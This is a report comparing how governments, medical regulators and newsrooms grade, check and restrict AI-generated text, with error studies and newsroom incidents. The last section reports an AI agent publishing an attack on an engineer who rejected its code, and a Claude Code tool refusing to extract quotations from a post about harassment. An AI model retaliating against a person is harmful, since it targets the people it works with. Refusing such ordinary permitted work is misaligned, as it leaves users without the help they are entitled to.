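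American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. Several departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied.

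Some agencies changed the grade instead. The Department of Energy moved two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise regraded an AI system for managing records. The Department of Energy's change may well have been correct, since Copilot is a general tool that staff probably use mostly for emails and meeting notes. But the grade also covers whatever staff later use Copilot for, and under the memo's definition it should depend on the decision the output supports. Because there are only two grades, whether nearly all of the safeguards apply depends on how an agency interprets the word "principal".

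### Clinical notes and clinical advice

Medical regulators mostly distinguish software that records care from software that advises on it. In the United States, Congress set the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that runs a clinic's administration is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. Software that advises on diagnosis or treatment is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work by displaying or analysing medical information. Its advice must go to a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the conditions are in the statute.

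AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have mostly entered American clinics as documentation software, without FDA review. An AI system that told a patient directly what medication to take would fail the third condition. Utah has nevertheless let such a system renew certain prescriptions in a state pilot.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2025) separates plain transcription from generated summaries. A product that only produces a transcript is probably not a medical device if a qualified user can easily verify the text. A product that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is one, and NHS organizations should expect it to have at least Class I status. Class I is the lowest class of medical device, and the manufacturer declares for itself that the product meets the rules. Software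 that makes a diagnosis can fall into a higher class that requires outside assessment. The clinician has to review the note before using it, whatever the product's class.

The English distinction between transcripts and summaries better fits what researchers know about errors, since what a summary leaves out can change what the next clinician does. The American boundary groups the two together because both are documentation, but it has the advantage of keeping the regulator out of a lot of harmless clerical software.

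### How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare 450 AI-drafted notes with transcripts of the consultations. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells AI scribes. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major.

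A rate per sentence makes the notes look safer than they are, because a clinician signs a whole note, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. The study's totals work out at about one major fabrication for every five notes and almost two major omissions for every three notes. Errors probably cluster, so the share of notes with at least one would be lower than these ratios suggest. The figures also average over 18 combinations of prompts and methods that the researchers were comparing, some much worse than others. They are therefore better evidence about the mix of errors than about any product on sale in late 2026. Major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one.

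Hospitals need to know how a model's notes compare with those that people write. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) had 22 physicians review summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Each stay had one summary written by a doctor and one by a language model, and the reviewers didn't know which was which. They rated the overall quality as about equal, but the model's summaries had an average of 2.91 errors, against 1.82 for the doctors'. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, both averages were low, but the model's was more than twice as high, at 0.84 against 0.36.

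Physicians in this study could rate two sets of summaries as equally good even though the model's set had 60% more errors. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent, which may have made up for the errors. Anyone who assesses such a tool by asking doctors whether they like the notes could miss the difference in errors. The reviewers saw the model's drafts unedited. In a hospital, a doctor would edit them first, and the error rate would then depend on how carefully she did it.

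### A discharge summary that steers treatment

A text generator writing a discharge summary only has to condense facts already in the record, but an error can still harm the patient, because the family doctor will use the summary to decide which medicines to continue and which tests to order. Suppose a patient has started a blood thinner that should stop after three months, and the summary leaves out the stop date. Even if everything in the summary is true, the patient may go on taking the drug for years, with a risk of serious bleeding.

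The hospital doctor who signs the summary can check it against the full record and has probably met the patient. The family doctor who receives it may have neither advantage, and reasonably assumes that the hospital got it right. Someone with access to the record therefore has to check the summary before it leaves the hospital. Even then, clinicians may disagree about which omissions matter, as the two reviewers in the OmitEHR study often did.

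The grading schemes would classify the summary differently. In England, it would probably count as the output of a medical device, if the NHS's reasoning about scribes also applies to software that works from written records. Under American device law, it looks like documentation. A hospital run by Veterans Affairs would also be subject to the federal memo, which lists treatment among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The hospital could argue that the family doctor's judgement, not the summary, is the principal basis for the treatment. But that argument is weak for a list of medicines that the next doctor copies into a prescription. A sensible hospital would grade the parts separately and check the list of medicines line by line, which it might not do for the description of the patient's recovery.

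### A harmless draft in a serious decision

An error in a low-risk text can become more harmful when someone reuses the text for another purpose. The Government of Canada excludes brainstorming, drafting documents and summarising an unclassified news article from its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as long as they don't affect anyone's rights or interests. Suppose an official has a text generator summarise news reports about a company for a team meeting, and nobody checks the summary because no decision depends on it. Six months later, a colleague finds it in a shared folder and attaches it to the company's permit application, where an officer may use it to make an administrative decision.

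The directive calls for a new assessment when a system's function or scope changes. That works when a department plans a new use for a tool, but it is less likely to work here, because nobody has changed the tool. Someone has copied a document that doesn't show how little it was checked. The practical remedy is to attach a note of what the text was for, which sources it used and whether anyone compared it with them. The colleague can then see that the summary needs a check before it goes into the file. Requiring all AI drafts to meet the highest standard would also solve the problem, but it would add so much work to ordinary drafts that staff would probably ignore the rule.

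Some tools that seem clerical inform decisions from the start. In March 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment of its Compensation Virtual Assistant, which searches pay policies and collective agreements and summarises the relevant rules for pay advisors. The department's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes it as a search tool. Summarising a policy is routine, but an advisor may use the summary to settle what an employee is owed. The summaries link to the original documents, so an advisor can at least check the rule before applying it.

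### High stakes and no way to check

Grading tasks by stakes alone leaves out whether anyone can find the errors. Copying a dose from a prescription has high stakes, but a nurse can check the copy against the original in seconds. Listing every previous case relevant to an asylum claim may have equally high stakes, but an officer would have to repeat the search to check the list. If both tasks get the same grade, they will get the same review, which will work much better for the dose.

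Defenders of these schemes can reply that most of them add a separate duty to review. Canada requires a person to make the final decision at the upper levels, the American memo requires human oversight suited to the use, and NHS England requires clinicians to review notes. The EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, likewise recommends more robust oversight for riskier processing and lighter oversight for the rest, but adds that how well oversight works depends heavily on how an organization designs and carries it out.

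Requiring an officer to review a generated case summary doesn't ensure that she has anything to compare it with. Two departments can therefore both report that a person made the final decision, even though one catches far more errors than the other. Suppose 2% of summaries contain an error that costs £50,000, so the expected loss without review is £1,000 per summary. If the officer in one department has the case file and time to read it, and finds 90% of the errors, the expected loss falls to £100. If the officer in the other has only the summary and finds 10%, it falls to £900.

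Medical rules come closer to closing the gap because some of them grade a task partly by how easily its output can be checked. The American exemption for clinical advice depends on whether the professional can review the basis for it, and the English treatment of transcripts depends on how easily a user can verify them. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about whether an algorithm can explain its outputs, but all the questions about the algorithm together are worth only 15 of the 169 points. The proposed Canadian log of overrides would help by showing which errors officers catch. To learn about the errors they miss, a department would need someone to recheck a sample of the decisions that officers left unchanged, using the full file.

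## Where newsrooms draw the line

News organizations mostly write their own rules for text generators. They list the tasks staff may delegate and those staff must do themselves. Unlike Canada's government, they seldom score the harm an error could do. Their lists usually allow transcription and forbid AI-written stories, but differ more over the work in between, such as translations, summaries and headlines.

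### The Associated Press, 2023 to 2026

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories appear in many other outlets, issued its first standards for generative AI in August 2023. At the time, only a handful of news organizations had begun to set any, according to Fortune (2023). AP staff could experiment with ChatGPT but could not use it to create publishable content. In *Standards around generative AI*, AP's Amanda Barrett told them to treat anything such a tool produced as "unvetted source material". They also could not use AI to add or remove anything in a photo, video or recording.

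The AP's rule required reporters to treat text from ChatGPT like an anonymous tip and confirm its claims before using them. Reporters didn't have to estimate how reliable the tool was, but they also lost most of the reason to delegate writing to it, since independently confirming every statement can take as long as reporting the story.

Barrett's *Updates to generative AI standards* describes three experiments that AP allowed in 2024. A model could translate English stories into Spanish, summarise a finished story, or suggest a headline. Each task starts from a story that an AP journalist has written, and an AP journalist edits the result before customers receive it, so the editor can compare it with the original. AP's Spanish-language staff, who can read both versions, edit the translations. AP also promised to label the translations, because translating can change a story considerably.

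Nikkei Asia publishes automatic translations and audio versions that no editor has reviewed, and its *Automatically generated content policy* disclaims liability for errors in them. Many people who use the translations can't read the English original, so they bear the risk of mistakes they are poorly placed to notice. Without the automatic version, though, some of them couldn't read the article at all.

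AP later built an editorial assistant for further experiments. According to *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*, the assistant also produces write-throughs, which are updated versions of a developing story. Updating a story is closer to drafting than summarising is. The editor has to check the new facts and whether anything in the old version is no longer true.

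By July 2026, AP allowed many more uses of AI. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which relied on a report by the site Digwatch, lists among them early-stage research, translation, transcription, summaries of documents and stories, headlines, search optimization, and help with grammar and spelling. A journalist must review every output, and AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement.

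AP may have changed its rules again since July. *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026), a media roundup dated 19 October, linked to an AP announcement of updated standards but gave no details, so it isn't clear whether this was a second revision or the July one. The AI chapter in the AP Stylebook is a separate document that advises journalists on how to write about the technology. AP expanded it in May (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*).

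### What counts as writing

MediaPost's summary of the July rules doesn't mention drafting a news story. Most other newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing and for creating images, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

The bans vary in wording. Civil Beat (2026), a nonprofit newsroom in Hawaii, pledged in October never to use AI to write stories. Axios does not create text with AI but lets it suggest headlines, which reporters then edit. Bloomberg News tells staff not to write or edit a story with it "from scratch". Fabrice Fries, chairman of the French news agency AFP, said that AI can assist the agency's journalism but that AFP cannot generate content with it (Chen, 2026, *Interview: Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*). At Ars Technica, an American technology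 site, software may recommend a change to a sentence but only a person may make it.

These rules leave much open to interpretation. If an Axios reporter accepts a suggested headline without changing a word, software has written the line most people will read. A newspaper that bans AI-written stories may still publish AI-written summaries of its journalists' stories, as one Norwegian daily does.

The German news agency dpa (2026) has a clearer test. Under its June 2026 directive, a dpa journalist must first create and verify an original contribution. Staff may then use AI to turn it into another form, such as an audio script or a summary, and a journalist must check the facts in the new version before publication. An editor can quickly check whether a verified original exists, which is much easier than deciding whether a tool "assisted" with a text or "generated" it.

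Japan's Asahi Shimbun classifies uses of AI by how much the AI contributed. Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026), an article credited to an "AIbot", reports that the newspaper's guideline of 1 November 2026 has three categories. Support covers collecting material, transcription and help with proofreading. When AI output goes into an article, the use counts as organising if the AI puts existing information together, and as generation if it has a large part in the text, data or structure. In cases of generation, the newspaper explains the AI's role to readers. Staff already use AI in some cases to draft routine items, such as notices and records.

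The AI's share of the work is a poor guide to the harm an error could do. A summary of a criminal trial would probably count as organising, yet leaving out the word "alleged" could defame somebody. An AI-drafted notice of a museum's opening hours would probably count as generation, though a mistake would at worst waste a reader's afternoon. The Asahi's categories are therefore more useful for deciding what to tell readers than how carefully to check. For checking, the newspaper relies on its reporters' existing duty to verify facts.

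### The case for letting a model draft

Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, let a model write first drafts. Their editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the job in January 2026. Reporters send their material to the specialist, Joshua Newman, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn it into an article. He and the reporter both check the result, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The arrangement resembles the old rewrite desks of American newspapers, where reporters phoned in the facts and a colleague wrote the story.

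The case for having a model draft the story is strong when the reporter has done the interviews. She has her notes and knows what happened and what each person told her, so she can recognize false statements in the draft. She is also the most likely to notice an omission, because she knows what the story should contain. She still does the most open-ended parts of the job, such as deciding whom to call and noticing when an answer makes no sense. The model only has to arrange material she has already judged worth using.

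The desk also gives reporters time for work that a model can't do. Writing had become a bottleneck because earlier AI tools had turned up more stories than the newsroom expected, and reporters were spending more time typing than ever. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, said that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting. Reporter Hannah Drown was covering a proposed land deal in rural Lorain County, where the state had been quietly assembling farmland for industry. The extra time let her sit at kitchen tables with residents and hear what the land meant to their families. A model's prose may be flatter than a reporter's, but that has to be weighed against interviews that might otherwise not have happened.

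The newsroom has found that the model gets quotations wrong more often than anything else. The assistants in the BBC and EBU study also misquoted sources, but misquotations are among the easiest errors to catch, since a reporter who has a recording can check the words against it. A desk could probably prevent many of them by having ordinary software copy the quotations from the notes and the model write only the text around them.

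The evidence for the desk comes mostly from the people who run it. Atassi said no errors had reached publication, but a newsroom only knows about the errors somebody has found. CJR's article doesn't count drafts or corrections, so it gives no error rate. If each reporter gains one day a week, the desk saves time overall only when it serves more than five reporters, because a full-time specialist works five days a week.

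Writing can also expose gaps in the reporting. Halfway through a draft, a reporter may realize that she never asked who owns the neighbouring field. If a model writes the draft smoothly without that information, she may not notice the gap until a reader does. Drown's comment that the system works as long as she provides the correct information suggests that reporters now have to catch such gaps while preparing their notes.

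The case is weakest where the reporter has done very little. Some reporters only forward a press release or a meeting transcript, then share the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk". They can still check the draft against the document, but they may know nothing else about the subject. If the press release leaves out a project's cost, neither the reporter nor Newman has any particular reason to notice.

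Other journalists responded angrily when Quinn announced the desk's success. An editor at HuffPost wrote that an editor who encouraged taking writing away from reporters should resign, and a column from the American Press Institute complained that Quinn hadn't explained how AI improved the journalism. Gina Chua, an editor at Semafor, was more favourable. She thought AI could plausibly write simple stories, and would do it better if a person looked at them first.

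### Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian

In *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi attribute such differences between newsrooms to who pays for the news. They compared Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian using policies, editorial guidelines, reports on trials and industry presentations published through 2025, and added a later change at the Guardian.

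Reuters uses AI to speed up its financial reporting. One tool analyses market data and another extracts facts from company press releases. The BBC mainly uses AI to rework existing journalism. At a Glance writes bullet-point summaries of longer articles, and Style Assist rewrites local stories in the BBC's house style, a task that can take a person about 30 minutes. A journalist must review and approve each AI-assisted story before publication.

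The Guardian had barred generative AI from creating text or images for direct publication except in specific, exceptional circumstances. In March 2026 it began to permit limited uses, such as transcribing audio, analysing parliamentary documents, and suggesting image descriptions for screen readers. A person must oversee each use, and a senior editor must give explicit permission. These conditions are strict for transcription, which Civil Beat treats as routine even though it bans AI-written stories.

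Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi conclude that funding, values and mission shape how an outlet uses AI. They expect commercial organizations to automate more, public broadcasters to keep more human oversight, and independent outlets to concentrate on stories that people report and write. This is plausible, but with only three organizations they can't separate the effect of funding from that of the work each one does. Reuters sells news to people who trade on it within seconds, so any owner would have a reason to automate that service. Commercial outlets also differ a good deal. Axios bars generated text, while Cleveland.com has a model write whole articles.

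The researchers also describe a "verification tax", the time staff spend checking AI output. It applies at Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian, which all still require a person to check. They differ more in which tasks they delegate than in whether anyone reviews the result.

### Market alerts and the traders who read them

Reuters can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds, and its journalists must verify any AI-generated claim before it goes out. In a few seconds an editor can compare one or two figures with the relevant line of a press release, but she can't read the whole release. The check is practical only because the task is so narrow. Even then, she might confirm a profit figure and miss a note that most of it came from selling a building.

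Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi argue that Reuters may be well placed to manage the risk, because traders quickly spot and react to errors. Suppose an alert misreports a company's $1.2 billion loss as a profit. Traders who have the company's statement open would notice almost at once, and Reuters could issue a correction within a minute. Errors in political or investigative reporting may go unnoticed for months or years.

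When traders spot a false alert quickly, fewer people act on it, but that doesn't undo the trades already made. The traders are also doing some of the checking, and they bear the loss when an error gets past Reuters. Errors are likely to be short-lived because traders react quickly, but that doesn't justify skipping the check before publication.

A more certain benefit is that Reuters learns about its mistakes. If customers report nearly every wrong figure, the number of corrections is a good estimate of how many errors its editors miss. Few other kinds of journalism have such a reliable count. Martin Schori, the former director of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without the paper getting a single email about it. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so the lack of emails is much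 weaker evidence of accuracy than a lack of corrections is at Reuters.

### The rules by task

The table lists what several outlets allow, with the date of each rule or description. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) is the source for the practices of VG and Bergens Tidende, two Norwegian newspapers.

| Task | Outlets that allow it | Conditions and refusals |
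|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Guardian (March 2026), AP (July 2026), Civil Beat (October 2026), Asahi (November 2026) | The Guardian requires a senior editor's permission |
| Translation | BBC (2025), AP (July 2026), Nikkei Asia (undated) | A journalist checks it at the BBC and AP, but nobody does at Nikkei Asia |
| Summaries | BBC (2025), dpa (June 2026), AP (July 2026), Bergens Tidende (November 2026) | A journalist checks each one |
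| Headlines | AP and Axios (July 2026), VG (November 2026) | A journalist reviews or edits the suggestion |
| Research | Guardian (March 2026), AP (July 2026), Asahi (November 2026) | AP limits it to early-stage research |
| Drafting stories | Cleveland.com (February 2026), Asahi for some routine items (November 2026) | Axios (July 2026), Civil Beat (October 2026), AFP and Bergens Tidende (November 2026) refuse |
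| Quotations | Cleveland.com, within drafts (February 2026) | The reporter and the rewrite specialist both check them |
| Fact-checking | dpa (June 2026) and AFP (November 2026), as an aid | A journalist makes the final judgement |
| Images | Axios, for some data visualizations (July 2026) | AP (2023), dpa (June 2026), Civil Beat (October 2026) and the Asahi (November 2026) refuse AI-made news images |

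AP's 2023 and 2024 standards, dpa's directive and Civil Beat's policy have no separate rule for quotations, even though the Cleveland desk found quotations to be the most error-prone part of a draft.

### Where the line follows ease of checking

The rules for transcription, translation, summaries and headlines mostly depend on whether someone can check the output. Most outlets allow the work as long as somebody compares the output with the recording or finished story.

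Bergens Tidende provides rare figures on how long such a check takes. The newspaper doesn't let AI write its stories, but it does let AI write a short version of a finished story, which the reporter checks before an editor does. The newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, told Trattner that a reporter needs three to five minutes to write a short version by hand. Checking the AI's version takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's check takes another minute or two. Vold guessed that one version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point.

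If the reporter's check averages one minute, writing by hand averages four, and an editor would look at the text either way, the newspaper saves three minutes a story, or 45 to 60 minutes a day on its 15 to 20 stories. The gain is modest and rests on one editor's estimates. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende helps fund his research centre.

The check is quick because the person making it wrote the story. Trattner contrasts this with a survey by BetterUp and Stanford researchers of 1,150 American employees, in which each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. In an office, the checker often has to work out what a right answer looks like before judging the AI's. The survey covered longer documents and relied on people's own reports, so the gap between minutes and hours is only a rough indication.

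At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model reviews the suggestions before journalists check them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejected attempts were bad, or how many bad ones got through.

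Newsrooms also don't trust AI tools enough to let them make the final decision in fact-checking. dpa considers AI unsuitable for the final verification of facts "at present". Axios has tested its editing assistant as a fact-checker, and Eileen O'Reilly, its head of standards, told CJR that the tool misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. She added that Axios was getting much closer to a good tool.

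Research is the main exception, and several outlets allow it even though gaps in a search are hard to detect. AP reporters used a tool to search more than 100 podcasts featuring Kash Patel, President Trump's choice to lead the FBI. They could check any passage it found by listening to the recording, but they couldn't confirm that it had found every relevant passage. The search was still sensible because reporters working by hand could probably have covered only a few of the recordings. An incomplete search can produce very useful leads, as long as reporters don't treat it as evidence that Patel never discussed a subject.

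### Where it follows the stakes

Potential harm influences the rules for images more obviously. A false news photograph can mislead people at a glance, and when an agency distributes one, its customers may publish it before anyone notices. dpa therefore bans AI-generated and AI-manipulated news images and binds its regular suppliers to the same rule by contract. AP's standards made an exception for an AI-generated image that is the subject of a story, if the caption clearly labels it.

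Newsrooms' published rules for generated text seldom distinguish between subjects. dpa's directive requires the same editorial review for a summary of a murder trial as for a summary of a football match. An editor probably reads the trial summary more carefully, but the directive doesn't require it. A newsroom that based review more closely on the potential harm might require a second reader for any generated text that accuses a named person of wrongdoing, and only a quick check for a football summary.

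The Asahi treats products that show AI-generated answers directly to readers as riskier than other uses, and the company must review them in advance and prepare for problems. Editors can't check each answer before a reader sees it, so the newspaper checks the product's design instead. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the American journalism institute Poynter, similarly allows chatbots to answer without prior human review if they have clear safeguards and rely on verified material, and if editors monitor them regularly.

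### Confidentiality, authorship and jobs

Some limits, most clearly those on confidential material, have little to do with whether the output is accurate. A transcript is easy to check, but if a reporter uploads an interview with a secret source to an outside service, the harm may occur before there is a transcript to review. AP's 2023 standards urged staff not to put confidential or sensitive information into AI tools, and the Asahi chooses services that don't train on what its journalists enter.

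The bans on drafting are partly about errors and partly about authorship. dpa refuses to distribute its own fully AI-generated editorial content under "the current state of AI technology", which leaves room for a change if the technology improves. Civil Beat bans AI-written stories because it considers writing the core of a journalist's job, a reason that would apply even if the model never made mistakes. It still promises to update its policy if its thinking changes.

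Authorship also explains why an outlet may welcome AI in some kinds of writing but not others. In a 2025 survey cited by CJR, the Institute for Nonprofit News found that drafting grant applications was among the most common uses of AI in its member newsrooms. A false claim in an application could cost a newsroom its funding, but readers don't see the application or expect a reporter to have written it.

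Reader trust is a related concern. The Danish outlet Zetland wants to feel like what its co-founder, Tav Klitgaard, calls "a very human product". For such a business, even an accurate AI-written article could be a mistake, because it isn't what subscribers paid for.

Other limits are about jobs and bargaining power. In December 2024 nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike over the proposed sale of the Observer, a Sunday newspaper. The Guardian's management allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude during the strike to suggest headlines and write photo descriptions, although it disputes the details. An editor can easily check both and quickly correct a bad photo description. But the National Union of Journalists objected because it saw the tools as a way to undermine the strike, so more accurate headlines wouldn't have resolved its complaint.

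Staff can also draw these lines by contract. In October 2026, unionized employees of the Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year agreement with new limits on the newspaper's use of AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. Managers can change a contract less easily than a policy, which protects staff but could also keep outdated rules in force. The question remains unsettled at AP and the Plain Dealer, where reporters have passionately disagreed with managers who insist that AI is valuable for reporting and drafting, according to CJR's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026).

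### How much the rules tell an editor

Almost all of these policies require human oversight, but few explain what the person should do. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's (CNTI) February 2026 review of 30 research articles, found that policies stress principles, seldom give practical guidance and rarely cover how to buy AI products. CNTI warns that research lags behind policy, so some newsrooms may have added detail since. In an example collected by OpenNews, the Texas Tribune promises not to publish AI-generated text without a "rigorous verification and editing process". The promise sets a high standard but doesn't specify whether editors should check every figure against its source or read the text through for sense.

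AP was more specific in its 2024 trials, naming the task, the source text and the kind of editor who would check the result. Newsrooms may also give staff more guidance and oversight than their public policies show. dpa has an internal practical guide with binding instructions, and Reuters has a committee, chaired by its editor-in-chief, that meets monthly to test tools against its standards and can shut one down.

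Some editors think detailed rules are the wrong approach. Klitgaard told CJR that lists of dos and don'ts soon become outdated, and that he doubts anyone at Zetland looks at its policy. He relies on training and an established editorial culture. That may work in a small newsroom where people know one another's habits, but it gives a new freelancer little guidance. The Wall Street Journal instead keeps written guidelines and aims to review them every six months, or after a big change in the technology.

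Newsrooms that require staff to check AI output also have to give them time to do it. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, for which Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders and experts, Sannuta Raghu of the Indian news site Scroll said that staff were getting tired from checking AI-assisted work so closely. Scroll now limits how much of it they have to review, one of the few rules based on the limits of checkers' attention. Most newsrooms seem to focus on the time AI saves. In a study of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, cited by the Reuters Institute, the most common measure of AI's success was efficiency, and 42% reported saving time.

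Reviewing texts one at a time can also miss errors that only show up across many. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often. An editor can't tell from a single article, but someone who examines 10,000 can. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organization that serves Spanish speakers in the United States, takes a similar approach with its chatbot for migrants. Its staff evaluate it every two weeks, and its contract with the supplier also provides for regular automated tests.

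## Errors that newsrooms published, and how they got through

Almost every newsroom policy on AI requires a person to check the output, but invented quotations, nonexistent books and garbled summaries have reached readers. At some outlets, nobody was assigned to check the text. At others, each person thought somebody else had checked it, the writer used AI without the editor knowing, or the text came from outside the newsroom. A different rule about which tasks to delegate would have prevented some of these errors, but others happened when people broke an existing rule, and only checking the text would have caught those.

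### Politico published without an editor

Politico, an American political news company, used AI in 2024 to write live summaries of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. In March 2025 it added Report-Builder, a tool it developed with Capitol AI. Paying subscribers could use it to generate policy reports of about 500 words that cited articles by Politico's journalists.

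Under a union contract that Politico's journalists ratified in 2024, the company had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. The contract also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

*Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) describes the union's complaints. Politico posted live summaries of events near the top of its homepage, outside its normal publishing system and with no human editing. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. An editor could have checked it against the video of the event. Report-Builder's reports also went to subscribers without editorial review. The tool described Roe v. Wade as current law, although the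 Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022, a mistake any political editor would have spotted without looking it up. It also made up lobbying causes for groups that don't exist.

The union took the dispute to an arbitrator, who ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025), the union's own announcement, reports that he found Politico had broken the contract by giving no notice, not bargaining and providing no human oversight. He reasoned that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was to gain speed by sacrificing accuracy and accountability, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work if accuracy and accountability were the minimum. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him calling some of the Report-Builder material "erroneous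 and even absurd".

Techdirt's article is hostile to Politico but also reports the company's defence. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, claimed that AI can't and shouldn't be held to the same ethical standards as journalists. But Politico put the summaries on its homepage and its brand on the reports, so readers had good reason to expect its usual standards. They might well accept a lower standard from an automated tool if they knew what they were getting.

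The decision is narrower than the union's publicity suggests. The words "as used in these instances" and "yet" do not rule out a better tool, or the same tool with an editor. But the duty to give notice would have applied even if the tools had made no mistakes.

Politico's leaders told staff they respected the decision but the company had to adapt quickly to a changing market (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). After months of negotiation, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026).

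An editor's check would probably have been enough for the live summaries, though it would have delayed them by a few minutes. Report-Builder was harder to fix that way because it wrote a new report for each request, and an editor would have had to read each one while the subscriber waited. Politico would have done better to limit the tool to finding relevant articles and showing extracts from them.

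Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, also skipped review deliberately. In 2025 it published AI-written articles under the names of invented journalists, with AI-generated portraits. An executive called the articles a limited test that no editor had reviewed, but one invented journalist accounted for almost half of what Marie Claire's Belgian site had published that year. The case is one of dozens in Tobitt (2026), *AI in journalism*, a running list kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette.

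### Everyone assumed someone else had checked

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index", which recommended 15 books. Several were nonexistent books attributed to real authors, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, told 404 Media that he had made the list with AI (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, 2025).

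The Sun-Times had licensed the supplement from King Features, which is owned by the publisher Hearst. King Features did not allow its writers to create content with AI, and Buscaglia hadn't disclosed that he had done so, according to Fortune (2025).

There were at least three chances to catch the error. According to Techdirt's *Whoops*, Buscaglia said he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the material, but hadn't this time. King Features could have checked the list before selling it, as could the Sun-Times before printing it, but the newspaper had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features. Victor Lim, an executive at the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had wrongly assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. The Philadelphia Inquirer also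 carried the supplement, and its newsroom wasn't involved either.

Readers had even less reason to suspect a problem. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that newspapers usually mark licensed content, but this supplement's cover carried only the Sun-Times's name. King Features fired Buscaglia, both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions, and Chicago Public Media said it would require its own editors to oversee such content.

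A new ban would not have helped, because King Features already had one. Searching for 15 titles at two minutes each would have taken half an hour, and the first few searches would probably have exposed the problem. Skipping them could still have looked sensible to the Sun-Times, since a second check adds little if the first was good. The newspaper could have asked King Features who had checked the list and how. Its new requirement that its own editors review the text is more reliable, provided they check it against other sources rather than just read it.

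### Uses of AI that editors couldn't see

In February 2026, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent and then found that the agent had published an attack on him. Edwards tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but it refused to process the post because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. During that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he put into the article as quotations, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

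According to Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the site's rule at the time allowed it to publish AI-generated material only if it was clearly labelled and included for demonstration. Edwards thought he was collecting someone else's words and did not intend to publish generated text. A reporter taking notes may not think of a rule about published material.

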